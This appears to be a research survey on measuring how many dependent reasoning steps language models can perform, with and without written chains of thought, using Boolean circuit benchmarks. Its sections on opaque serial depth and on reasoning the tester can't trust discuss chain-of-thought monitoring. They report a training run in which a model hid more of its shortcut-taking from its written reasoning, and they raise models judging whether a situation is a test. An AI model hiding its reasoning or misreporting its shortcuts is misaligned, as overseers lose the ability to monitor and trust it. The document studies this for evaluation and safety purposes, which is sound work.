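Cutting works less well on a general circuit because many gates above the cut may read values from below it, and each of those values doubles the number of cases. If the width is fixed and the gates are in order, the number of cases is also fixed, so evaluating these circuits is in NC1 too. Without a limit on width, evaluating circuits is complete for P, so a fixed-depth solver for it would give a fixed-depth solver for every problem in P.

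The table shows which conclusions about answer-only models are certain. "Fixed precision" means a fixed number of bits per number, and "growing precision" means the version to which the TC0 limit applies.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| One pass with fixed precision can't evaluate XOR chains of every length | Proved |
| *T* written tokens are enough for a circuit of *T* gates | Proved |
| One pass with growing precision can't evaluate every nested expression | True if TC0 and NC1 differ |
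| One pass with growing precision can't evaluate every circuit | True if TC0 and P differ |

Most researchers believe that these classes differ, but the proofs of autumn 2026 don't seem to have settled the matter. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that in October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was about the time needed to find inputs that make a formula true. In November, Anthropic proved that VP and VNP differ, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), those two classes concern circuits that add and multiply, not circuits of logic gates.

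Judging by its titles, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's October results, contains no proof that TC0 differs from NC1 or P. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle either conjecture in the table.

This could change quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects a proof that P and NP differ before long, because AI systems have begun to prove lower bounds that had seemed almost as hard to prove. Widely used assumptions can also turn out to be false, as happened with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results depended on.

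### Small models trained on circuits

Li and colleagues tested their theory by training small transformers to evaluate random circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. The prompt listed the gates in order, with four tokens for each gate: its type, the two gates it read and its own number. The researchers compared three kinds of training:

- **No steps:** the model learned to give only the final answer.
- **Hints:** the model also learned to predict each gate's type, input values and result while reading the prompt, but these predictions never became part of its input.
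- **Written steps:** the model learned to write the same information one token at a time, and could use what it had written.

Hints helped, but written steps gave much better results, especially in models with few layers. The hints were included to test whether written steps help only because worked solutions contain more information for a model to learn from than bare answers do. If so, hints should have helped as much as written steps.

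The results followed the same pattern when models had to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, another task that probably can't be done in a fixed number of parallel steps. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing. On addition modulo 7, which can be done in parallel, even shallow models with hints did well on sequences of moderate length.

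Models that wrote out their steps had to predict every step correctly, not only the answer, so the scoring didn't favour them. Random circuits of AND and OR gates also tend to have shortcuts, which should have helped the models that answered at once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that writing adds usable steps. But the researchers trained each model on one task in one fixed format, so the experiment can't show how deep a circuit a general-purpose model can handle.

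### From theory to an actual threshold

The theorems apply when questions keep growing but the number of layers stays fixed. A benchmark with at most 32 levels has a largest question, so the theory doesn't rule out a model that answers every question in one pass. Li and colleagues' transformers learned to tell whether a count was odd or even without written steps, although a model with fixed precision must fail at this once the sequences are long enough. The researchers explain that their sequences were too short for the limit to matter.

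Counting layers doesn't give a threshold either. A layer can do more than one gate's worth of work, and a model can merge several levels of a circuit. But a model may also have enough layers for a method it never learned.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a path-finding task to study what models learn to do in one pass. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model gets a list of all the connections and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. The branches all look alike, so the model has to trace the path back from the end, and the length of the branch sets the number of steps.

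| Model and condition | Most steps |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off, no examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off, examples in the prompt | 7 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained and tested on the same length | 5 |
| Best models trained on shorter paths than the test | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the path | 20, the longest tested |

The standard for success was low, since a model only had to do detectably better than chance with at least one of the five numbers of branches tested. A threshold of 75% would have given lower figures for some models. Models failed on a graph with only 13 points but long branches, and solved larger graphs with shorter branches, so prompt length didn't cause the failures.

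Models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, while models trained on five steps could partly solve those lengths. The models trained on longer paths evidently had enough layers, but hadn't found the method when they could learn only from complete solutions to long problems. Earlier researchers had trained small models on a mixture of short and long problems, and those models could trace at least 15 steps in one pass. A model's answer-only threshold therefore depends on its training, and better training could raise it without any change in architecture.

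Following a path is like working through a shuffled list of gates, because each step requires finding the right line. But a gate usually requires two lookups and an operation, so GPT-5.4's seven steps can't be treated as a circuit depth of seven.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A tester can give a model more tokens to process without letting it write any reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested this on 907 fairly easy competition maths problems and on generated arithmetic with five to seven operations. The prompt included ten solved examples and told the model to reply with only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", so the model had to continue with the answer.

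Some prompts repeated the question several times, while others added filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. On the competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% with either method. Rows of dots and Latin placeholder text worked about as well as counting. With 12,000 tokens for reasoning, the same model scored 90.6%, so either method closed only about an eighth of the gap.

The table shows the arithmetic results for five models.

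| Model | Question once | Question ten times | Numbers from 1 to 100 as filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

Filler tokens can help because the model can do extra calculations while processing them, before it answers. But the tester chose the filler in advance, so the model can't use it to write down an intermediate result and continue from it. In circuit terms, filler adds width but no depth, so it should help most when a question involves many independent calculations, and least when it involves a long chain in which each calculation depends on the one before.

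Repeating the question also helps when a line in a shuffled circuit refers to later gates, because the model has already read those gates by the time it reaches the second copy. Repetition should therefore help more with shuffled circuits than with ordered ones, which a tester can check.

Filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 21 points, so testing with only one filler prompt can make a model look much weaker than it is. The amount of filler also matters. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on arithmetic with 1,000 numbers as filler than with 100. Greenblatt's problems involved a lot of arithmetic, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to logic.

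### Measuring answer-only ability in human time

Ward, Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compared tasks by the time people need to do them. Unlike circuit depth, this measure can be used to compare a logic puzzle with a programming question. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that included maths, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. Prompts and restrictions on output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

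The researchers fitted a curve much like the one for circuits, with the logarithm of human time in place of depth. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For GPT-5.5 without written reasoning, this was about three minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. If that continued, it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, but these are rough guesses because the interval is so wide.

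For comparison, an earlier study found that the time horizon for software tasks doubled every 182 days when models could write out their reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, as most of the later gains came from written reasoning. This suggests the gap between performance with and without written reasoning is growing over time as well as with depth, though the two studies used different tasks.

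Many of the human times were estimates. The team had real data for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and relied on Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. As a check, they also measured each question by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve it. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon had doubled every 437 days.

GPT-5.4 managed seven path-finding steps, which a person can do in well under a minute. This is compatible with the three-minute result because the time a person takes doesn't measure how many steps must be done in sequence. A person may spend three minutes recalling a fact that a model already knows, or doing several separate sums that a model can do in parallel. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall. Circuits are useful because the tester knows how many steps depend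 on one another.

### Opaque serial depth

Safety researchers want to know how much a model can do without writing because developers read its written reasoning to look for dangerous plans. This kind of monitoring works best if the model can't plan anything complicated without writing it down. Ward and colleagues argue that three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term plans to gain power. (Whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

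One can also calculate an upper limit from a model's design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation between points that people can read, such as written tokens. It treats the model as a circuit whose gates take at most two numbers each. Adding four numbers therefore takes two levels, one to add them in pairs and one to add the results, and adding 1,024 numbers takes ten.

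The calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 levels for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These limits are far above the handful of steps that models managed in the path-finding tests, partly because each level is a single arithmetic operation and a useful step of reasoning may take many.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives more specific rules for what counts as readable. The model must have learned its tokens from material that people can understand, and its developers can't have added new outputs that have no meaning to people or retrained it to use the tokens as a code for its internal states. Reasoning that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable, so a low opaque serial depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning. The advantage of these rules is that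 a developer can apply them before training begins.

For a standard transformer, they give the approximate formula

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. With 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. The team's rules for gates differ from Google's, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

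Depth has grown slowly in open models, and none that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000. A model that passes its internal state from one step to the next without turning it into text could be much deeper. A hundred such steps in the model above would give a depth of 492,000. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report depth, partly because the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has put the depth of GPT-6 Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

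A model may fall far short of the calculated depth, which is only an upper bound. An answer-only score gives a lower bound, since better prompts or training might raise it. A circuit benchmark can't show exactly where a model's ability lies between the two, but it expresses the lower bound as a number of dependent steps.

### Reading the two scores together

The table gives invented thresholds for four models on the 32-level benchmark, each of which illustrates a different pattern.

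| Model | Answer only | Answer only, with filler | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 26 | Above 32 |
| B | 5 | 5 | Above 32 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 8 | Above 32 |

**Both scores are high (model A).** The model may be able to carry out many steps internally, but the tester should first rule out hidden reasoning. Some services let a model reason out of sight before it replies, so a one-word answer doesn't prove that the model used only one pass. The tester can switch reasoning off, supply the start of the reply where the service allows it, and check that the reported number of output tokens includes hidden ones. The tester can also compare response times. Every question about a circuit in this benchmark has a prompt of the same length, so a model that takes longer on deeper questions is probably using hidden reasoning. Running an open model on the tester's own computer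 removes most of the doubt.

If there was no hidden reasoning, the model may have used a shortcut. The benchmark's XOR and NOT gates let a solver merge all 32 levels in five rounds, so a model could reach a threshold of 26 without computing 26 levels one after another. The tester can repeat the test with the version that includes AND gates and carries more values forward. If the threshold falls sharply for answers alone but not for written reasoning, the model probably merged levels in the original test.

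**Only the score with written reasoning is high (model B).** The theory and the path-finding results both predict this pattern. The model can evaluate deep circuits when it writes out its reasoning, but it couldn't do so in one pass with the prompt used in the answer-only condition. A different prompt might let it handle a few more levels, as adding examples did for GPT-5.4. Some of the written tokens may not have been needed, since a model can solve a circuit in 1,500 tokens and use another 5,000 to check it.

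**Both scores are low (model C).** The gap may be small because writing makes little difference to this model, or just as easily because the model misread the notation, gave up or ran out of tokens. Questions with one or two gates will show whether it can read the notation, and the counts of truncated and missing answers will show whether it finished. If neither is the problem, the model probably makes too many mistakes per gate to benefit from more steps. For monitoring, this small gap means something very different from model A's, because model A could do a great deal without writing and model C can't do much even with it.

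**The answer-only score rises with filler (model D).** The model can use extra tokens that contain no information about the question, so the plain answer-only score understates what it can do without visible reasoning. The rise doesn't mean that the model can take more sequential steps than its layers allow. To see whether the benefit comes from parallel work, the tester can compare narrow and wide circuits of the same depth. A tester who tries several kinds and amounts of filler should choose among them on one set of circuits and measure the threshold on another, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

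## Checking whether the written steps lead to the answer

If a model solves deep circuits only when it can write out its steps, it presumably uses those steps, but its scores alone don't prove this. The tester can learn more by checking the steps. In most subjects this requires an expert or another model, but a circuit's generator has already computed the value of every gate, so a short program can grade the whole chain of thought.

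### Grading each step

The grader can work like this:

1. Find every place where the model gives a gate a value, such as "g3 = true".
2. Compare each value with the true one.
3. Apply the gate's rule to the input values the model had written by then, which gives the value implied by its own earlier steps.
4. Mark the first value that doesn't follow from the earlier steps as the first error.

The table grades an invented chain for the six-gate circuit, in which A and C are true and B and D are false.

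| Gate | Model's value | True value | Implied by earlier steps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 = A AND B | false | false | false | Right |
| g2 = B OR C | true | true | true | Right |
| g3 = g1 XOR g2 | false | true | true | First error |
| g4 = NOT g3 | true | false | true | Follows from the error |
| g5 = g3 AND D | false | false | false | Right |
| g6 = g4 OR g5 | true | false | true | Follows from the error |

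Three of the six values are wrong, but the model made only one mistake. The tester can calculate the error rate per gate by dividing the number of steps that don't follow by the number of gates, instead of inferring it from the accuracy curve. If the model also writes out the inputs, the grader can identify the kind of mistake. In "g3 = false XOR false = false", for example, the model applied XOR correctly but miscopied g2.

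Models often go back and correct a step. *OPV* (2025), a method for checking long solutions, instructs the checker to consider only the last revision, and the same rule suits circuits. Models also skip gates. The grader can fill in a skipped gate's value from the values around it, but should count that gate separately, because nobody can tell whether the model computed it correctly.

Finding the values is the hardest part because models lay out their work in many ways. In one experiment, *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) asks only for each operation's number followed by T or F, which a program can easily read. But a required format can change how well a model reasons, so the tester could use it for a sample of the questions and check that accuracy stays about the same.

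Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, graded the steps of Boolean problems automatically in this way and found that 0.2% of the steps Llama 3.1 8B wrote were wrong. They also tried to recognise wrong steps from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.76, and methods that used only the model's output probabilities scored at most 0.59. Since all of these are less accurate than an exact grader, there is little reason to use them when one is available.

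### Four possible outcomes

The steps can be right or wrong, and so can the answer.

| Steps | Answer | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model worked out the circuit |
| Right | Wrong | The model gave an answer that contradicts its own steps |
| Wrong | Right | The mistake didn't matter, a second one cancelled it, or the model guessed |
| Wrong | Wrong | The mistake carried through to the answer |

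In yes/no tasks, models often write wrong steps but give the right answer. Similarly, in PROLONG, they sometimes correctly rejected a statement but named the wrong missing fact. *Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies* (2023), an early study of small arithmetic problems, found three ways a model can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. One of its questions gives A = 1, B = 2 + A, C = 5 + B and D = 3 + A, and asks for C, which is 8. A model can still answer 8 if it writes a wrong step but continues as if it had written the right one, uses a wrong value that happens to give the right result, or makes a mistake about D, which C doesn't depend on.

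In circuits, AND and OR gates can also hide a mistake, and in an XOR chain two mistakes cancel out.

The table shows how often a chain with a mistake still ends in the right answer, assuming the model has an independent 1% chance of error at each gate and carries any wrong value into later steps correctly. In the "spreading" circuit, any mistake makes the final value no better than a guess, so half of all wrong chains end in the right answer.

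| Gates | Chains with a mistake | Wrong chains with a right answer, XOR chain | Right answers that come from wrong chains, XOR chain | Right answers that come from wrong chains, spreading circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 34 | 29% | 14% | 5% | 17% |
| 69 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 33% |
| 200 | 87% | 43% | 74% | 76% |

For the spreading circuit, if accuracy is *a*, the share of chains without a mistake is 2*a* − 1. At the 75% threshold, only half the chains are fully correct, and a third of the right answers come from chains that contain a mistake.

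The tester can also report a stricter score, which counts an answer only if every step it depends on is right. Guessing then rarely works, because even nine random gate values are all correct only 1 time in 512. But the stricter score penalises a model that skips steps it can do without writing them down, so it should appear next to the ordinary accuracy.

A model can also write correct steps and then give a wrong answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested models on general-knowledge and maths questions, then challenged their answers over eight more rounds with remarks such as "Are you sure?" In one case, Qwen3-32B's reasoning returned to the right answer, C, but its reply was D. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, its reasoning still reached the right answer in about half of the cases where its reply first turned wrong. With thinking switched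 off, that share was 13% to 15%.

The researchers conclude that reasoning creates this gap between steps and answer. Reasoning also made the model give in less often, on 12% of questions instead of 30% in one of the two sets. The share of questions on which it gave in despite sound reasoning therefore rose only from about 4% to 6%. Qwen3-32B itself classified what each chain concluded, and GPT-4o checked only a sample of those classifications. A circuit grader avoids the errors that a model can make in this step.

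### The Novel Operator Test

The Novel Operator Test, released in April 2026, found cases in Boolean logic where models wrote correct steps but gave wrong answers, even though nobody was arguing with them. The test was designed to show whether models follow an operator's definition or rely on its familiar name. It uses AND, OR, XOR and IF-THEN, four operators with unfamiliar rules and invented names (BLIF, TARN, QUEX and DREM), and a control called ZENT, which is XOR under an invented name. Since ZENT changes only the name, poor results on it mean the name is causing the errors. A model that does well on ZENT but badly on the other invented operators is having trouble with their rules.

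Each question gives the operator's full truth table and asks the model to evaluate a chain such as (A BLIF B) BLIF C. One operator, BLIF, is true only when its first input is true and its second is false. If A and C are true and B is false, the part in brackets is true, so the chain becomes "true BLIF true", which is false. The designers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 70B, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, all from 2024 or 2025, on chains of depth 1 to 10, with 50 questions per operator and depth. They tested QwQ at fewer depths because it was expensive to run.

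GPT-4o had trouble at depth 2 and then recovered.

| Operator | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Average tokens at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| XOR | 100% | 62% | 92% | 98% | 1 |
| TARN | 100% | 36% | 98% | 98% | 5 |
| DREM | 100% | 54% | 98% | 100% | 20 |
| QUEX | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 49 |
| ZENT | 100% | 82% | 98% | 100% | 52 |

The last column explains most of the dip. The designers told GPT-4o to answer only "True" or "False", and at depth 2 it often did so without any working. ZENT has the same rule as XOR, but GPT-4o did better on it, probably because the strange name made it more likely to write out the steps. GPT-4o needed no working for AND, probably because a single false input can make a whole chain of ANDs false. When the designers asked GPT-4o to show its work, its accuracy on TARN at depth 2 rose from 33% to 100%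 on 30 questions.

Llama 3.1 70B had the same problem on deeper chains. Its accuracy on QUEX fell to 40% at depth 9, where its wrong answers averaged 2 tokens and its right answers averaged 340. It scored 92% to 100% on ZENT, so the unfamiliar rule seems to have caused the difficulty. GPT-4o and o3-mini stayed at 99% or above on the deeper chains.

Claude Sonnet 4 failed in a different way. Its accuracy dipped at depth 7 and recovered at depth 8. In all 31 of its mistakes at depth 7, it worked through the seven steps correctly, then answered "false" when the right answer was "true". A second run with new questions produced 34 mistakes of the same kind, and changing the temperature made no difference. In chains that mixed several operators, 17 of its 19 mistakes also came after correct steps.

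The designers conclude that an unfamiliar name alone doesn't stop a model from reasoning. Claude's steps support this, but the name may still have affected how Claude reported the result. At depth 7, Claude made ten mistakes on ZENT and none on XOR, a difference that would rarely arise by chance with 50 questions each.

One speculative explanation is that depth 7 is where the chain first becomes too long for Claude to read off the answer reliably, and that Claude becomes more careful from depth 8. But the responses averaged only about 350 tokens, and length doesn't explain why every mistake went in the same direction. A tester who sees this pattern should check whether the model gave its answer before the steps, because then the answer can't have depended on them. The program that reads the answers could also have picked out the wrong word.

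The mistakes disappeared when a different prompt told the model to look up each step in the truth table and fill in the result before moving on. This prompt raised accuracy by up to 62 points at depth 2. At depth 7, Claude made no mistakes on 300 questions.

A 256-token limit on responses also nearly led the designers to report, wrongly, that an operator's name affected accuracy. The models wrote longer responses about the unfamiliar operator ZENT than about XOR, and the limit cut them off, so the models scored 30 to 54 points lower on ZENT at depth 5. When the designers raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy on ZENT rose from 44% to 100%.

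### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

Even when the steps and the answer are both right, the model might not have used the steps to reach the answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a general test for this, in which the tester replaces one step with a contradictory one, has the model regenerate everything after it, and compares the new answer with the old.

For the six-gate circuit with its original inputs, a correct chain begins "g1 = false, g2 = true, g3 = true". The tester changes g3 to false, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. A model that relies on the written steps will get true for g4, false for g5 and true for g6, so its answer will change from "false" to "true".

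The edit must be one that should change the answer. When D is true, changing g3 should make no difference, so that edit is a useful control. If the answer changes anyway, the edit has disrupted the model in some other way. Disruption is hard to detect in a yes/no task because a disrupted model that answers at random will give the predicted answer half the time. Requiring several output bits at once makes such chance matches rare.

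Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, addressed the same problem with questions that had many possible answers. Each question required a chain of two to six lookups among invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y". When they changed a step in Qwen3-4B's text so that it led to a particular wrong answer, the model gave that answer 88.2% of the time.

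They then changed the model's internal activity instead of the text. At the words stating a step, they substituted activity recorded from a run in which that step had a different value. The answer now followed the new value 76.9% of the time, compared with about 11% when they made the same change at a random place. They argue that editing the text exaggerates how much models depend on their steps.

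That is probably partly true, but some of the gap may come from the method. When the researchers changed the original fact in the question in the same way, the answer followed only 83% of the time, so the method couldn't have reached 88%. The difference between models is more striking. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figure fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, so its written steps had less to do with its answers as the questions got longer. For Qwen3-4B, it stayed between 75% and 79%. Both models are small and from the same family, so the result may not hold for the leading models.

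Edits can also mislead if the tester leaves the final answer in place. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished solutions to school maths problems and put mistakes in the last third. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points. After Garcia removed the closing line that stated the answer, the same kind of mistakes lowered it by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying that line. When the reasoning was right but the last line was wrong, models with about 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model about 1% of the time.

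Garcia recommends first testing whether the model can answer from the question alone. For circuits, this means editing chains only at depths well beyond the model's answer-only threshold. On a shallow circuit, the answer may stay the same after an edit just because the model didn't need the steps.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous on deep circuits too. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or removing a single step of a finished chain rarely mattered, and attributed this to repetition, because models can recover the answer from other steps. A strong model may also notice the false value, recompute it from the circuit and continue correctly. The tester therefore needs to read what the model writes after the edit. If it writes "g3 should be true", it is using and checking its steps. If it accepts that g3 is false, continues from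 there and still gives the original answer, the answer came from somewhere other than the written steps.

### Reasoning that the tester can't see or trust

All of these checks require the model's actual reasoning, which companies often don't provide. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Google removed developers' access to the raw reasoning of its Gemini models. In *Massive Regression*, a post on Google's forum, a user complained that with only summaries they could no longer correct the model's wrong assumptions and would have to guess. A summary can omit or tidy up a mistake, so the tester can't use it to count errors per gate. Asking the model to list the gate values in its reply is only a partial substitute, because it may write the list after it has found the answer.

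A model may do some of its reasoning without words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual written sequence.

Training can also make a model write less about shortcuts without making it take fewer of them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's full report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

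In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the thoughts, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, though it comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which could have increased with training anyway.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents can make a model's reasoning misleading, and that later models trained on its text may reason misleadingly too. This doesn't always happen. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that earlier studies disagreed about whether this kind of training makes reasoning harder to monitor.

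Developers have little reason to penalise a line such as "g3 = true", so training may be less likely to make a model hide its steps on circuit problems than its discussions of cheating. Rewards for short answers are a more likely problem, because they could teach a model to leave out steps it still carries out internally.

### What a correct, wrong or missing chain shows

A correct chain on a deep circuit is strong evidence that the model computed the values, because it could hardly have guessed 120 of them. But it doesn't prove that the answer came from those values, as Claude's 31 mistakes show. The tester needs the edits to establish that, and the result applies only to the model and type of circuit tested.

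When the written steps contain a mistake, a tester can find the first one and often identify its kind. If the answer is right anyway, that one question is no evidence that the model can evaluate the circuit. With many such questions, the tester can pick out those where the last written value is wrong and check how often the model's answer is right. A model that takes its answer from its written steps will be wrong nearly every time. A model that is right in 80% of these cases must be getting the answer another way, perhaps through a shortcut or unwritten computation, so the mistakes in its text are weak evidence about its ability.

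If the tester sees only the answer and no written steps, they can still measure a difficulty threshold, but they can't tell how the model reached it or why the model failed beyond it. The model may still have reasoned in hidden steps, so the result belongs with the scores for written reasoning, with a note that nobody could check the steps.

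## What a circuit score says about other abilities

Suppose a model reaches depth 24 on the 32-level benchmark when it writes out its reasoning, and depth 6 when it has to answer at once. These results measure only how well it handles circuits of XOR and NOT gates in one notation. Most readers will want to know whether the model is also better at checking code, following instructions or planning, but that requires evidence from other tasks.

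### Arguments for and against the test

A circuit has one right answer, which a program computes. Hand-written questions are much harder to get right. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues began with 315 groups of questions, each with an original and four variants. They dropped 64 groups because fewer than three out of four people could solve the original. An audit then removed another 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording or an inaccurate reference answer, leaving 136. They also needed a language model to grade the replies.

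New circuits are easy to generate. The prompt can state every rule the model needs, so a low score doesn't mean that the model lacks knowledge of law or chemistry. Circuits can also be made much harder, though the model's context window limits their size. At 12 tokens per gate, a million-token window fits about 83,000 gates.

The main objection is that the test is narrow. A circuit lays out the steps, so the solver never has to decide what to do next. In real work, choosing the steps is often the hard part, and people can catch mistakes by running a program or asking a colleague. But a narrow test makes failures easier to explain. A model that fails at a long office task may have lacked knowledge, misunderstood the request or lost track halfway through. When a model fails on a circuit, losing track is the most likely of the three causes.

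Training on a circuit generator is a more serious problem, since it can let a small model score as well as one about 100 times its size. Keeping circuit families private and having developers disclose such training reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Another objection is that a few lines of code can solve any circuit. If a model can run code, its unaided score matters little in practice. The score matters more when a task is hard to turn into a program, or when a safety researcher wants to know how much a model can work out without writing anything, since it can't run code in the middle of a forward pass.

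These replies justify running the test, but they don't show that its results carry over to anything else.

### Whether other generated tasks agree

If circuits measured a general ability to follow long procedures, models should rank in roughly the same order on other generated tasks. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, compared five models on three tasks, each with 5 to 50 steps:

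- **Grid:** track the numbers in a 3×3 grid through rotations, shifts and swaps.
- **Variables:** track seven variables, each holding a different digit, through instructions such as "set X to Y plus Z".
- **Alliances:** track relations between ten agents as new alliances and rivalries form, including everything that follows from them (the friend of a friend is a friend, and so on).

The table gives the share of right answers over all lengths, from about 400 questions per model and task.

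| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2% | 71.2% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.0% | 30.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek | 19.8% | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

The same three models beat the other two on every task, but the gaps among those three vary. They are nearly tied on the grid task, while Claude is far ahead on the variables task. The three gave too few right answers on the alliances task to rank them with confidence. Claude gave about 25, and 56% of those followed a mistake in its written steps, compared with 14.5% of right answers across the whole benchmark.

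Chapra and colleagues also estimated each model's chance of getting a single step right. Their estimates imply that Claude would have a 50% chance of completing about 9 steps on the grid, 53 on variables and 5 on alliances. These figures are rough, because accuracy didn't fall at a constant rate. On ten-step grids, Claude's predicted accuracy was 48%, but its actual accuracy was 25%. Even so, the number of steps Claude could manage clearly depended on the task.

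Part of the reason is that a "step" involves different amounts of work in the two tasks. A new alliance can affect any of the 45 pairs among ten agents, while the variables task has only seven values to update. Chapra and colleagues suspect that the alliance task exposes a limit in how these models are built, but the evidence for that is thin. They tested no specialised reasoning models, and numbering the agents' positions in the prompt raised Claude's score on 15-step problems from 0 to 4 out of 20.

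The variables task is the most like a circuit of the three, because its values have names and each update follows a stated rule. A good circuit score is some reason to expect a good score on that task, but much less reason to expect one on alliances. Stable Counting Capacity also correlated only weakly to moderately with other benchmarks. A tester making a claim about long procedures in general should run several kinds of generated task and report a threshold for each.

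### Reasoning or amount of work

Adding gates makes a circuit longer, but each gate is as easy as before. A higher threshold might therefore show that a model can do more work without a mistake, not that it can solve harder problems.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Nature, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues make this distinction for many well-known benchmarks. They had GPT-4o rate each question on 18 scales, using written definitions of every level, and found that its ratings agreed well with people's. Some scales cover logical and quantitative reasoning, others cover knowledge of various subjects, and one, called volume, covers the amount of work the question takes.

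By these ratings, many "reasoning" benchmarks are hard for reasons other than the reasoning they require. GPQA Diamond is harder than the full set of GPQA science questions mainly because it requires more knowledge. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is hard largely because its questions are long and unusual. The school maths problems in GSM8K require little reasoning, so a near-perfect score is not evidence of advanced reasoning.

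Zhou and colleagues apply the same argument to the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Adding disks or checkers greatly increased volume, while reasoning demands stayed around the middle of the scale. They conclude that the collapse in accuracy came mainly from volume, so it was poor evidence that the models couldn't reason.

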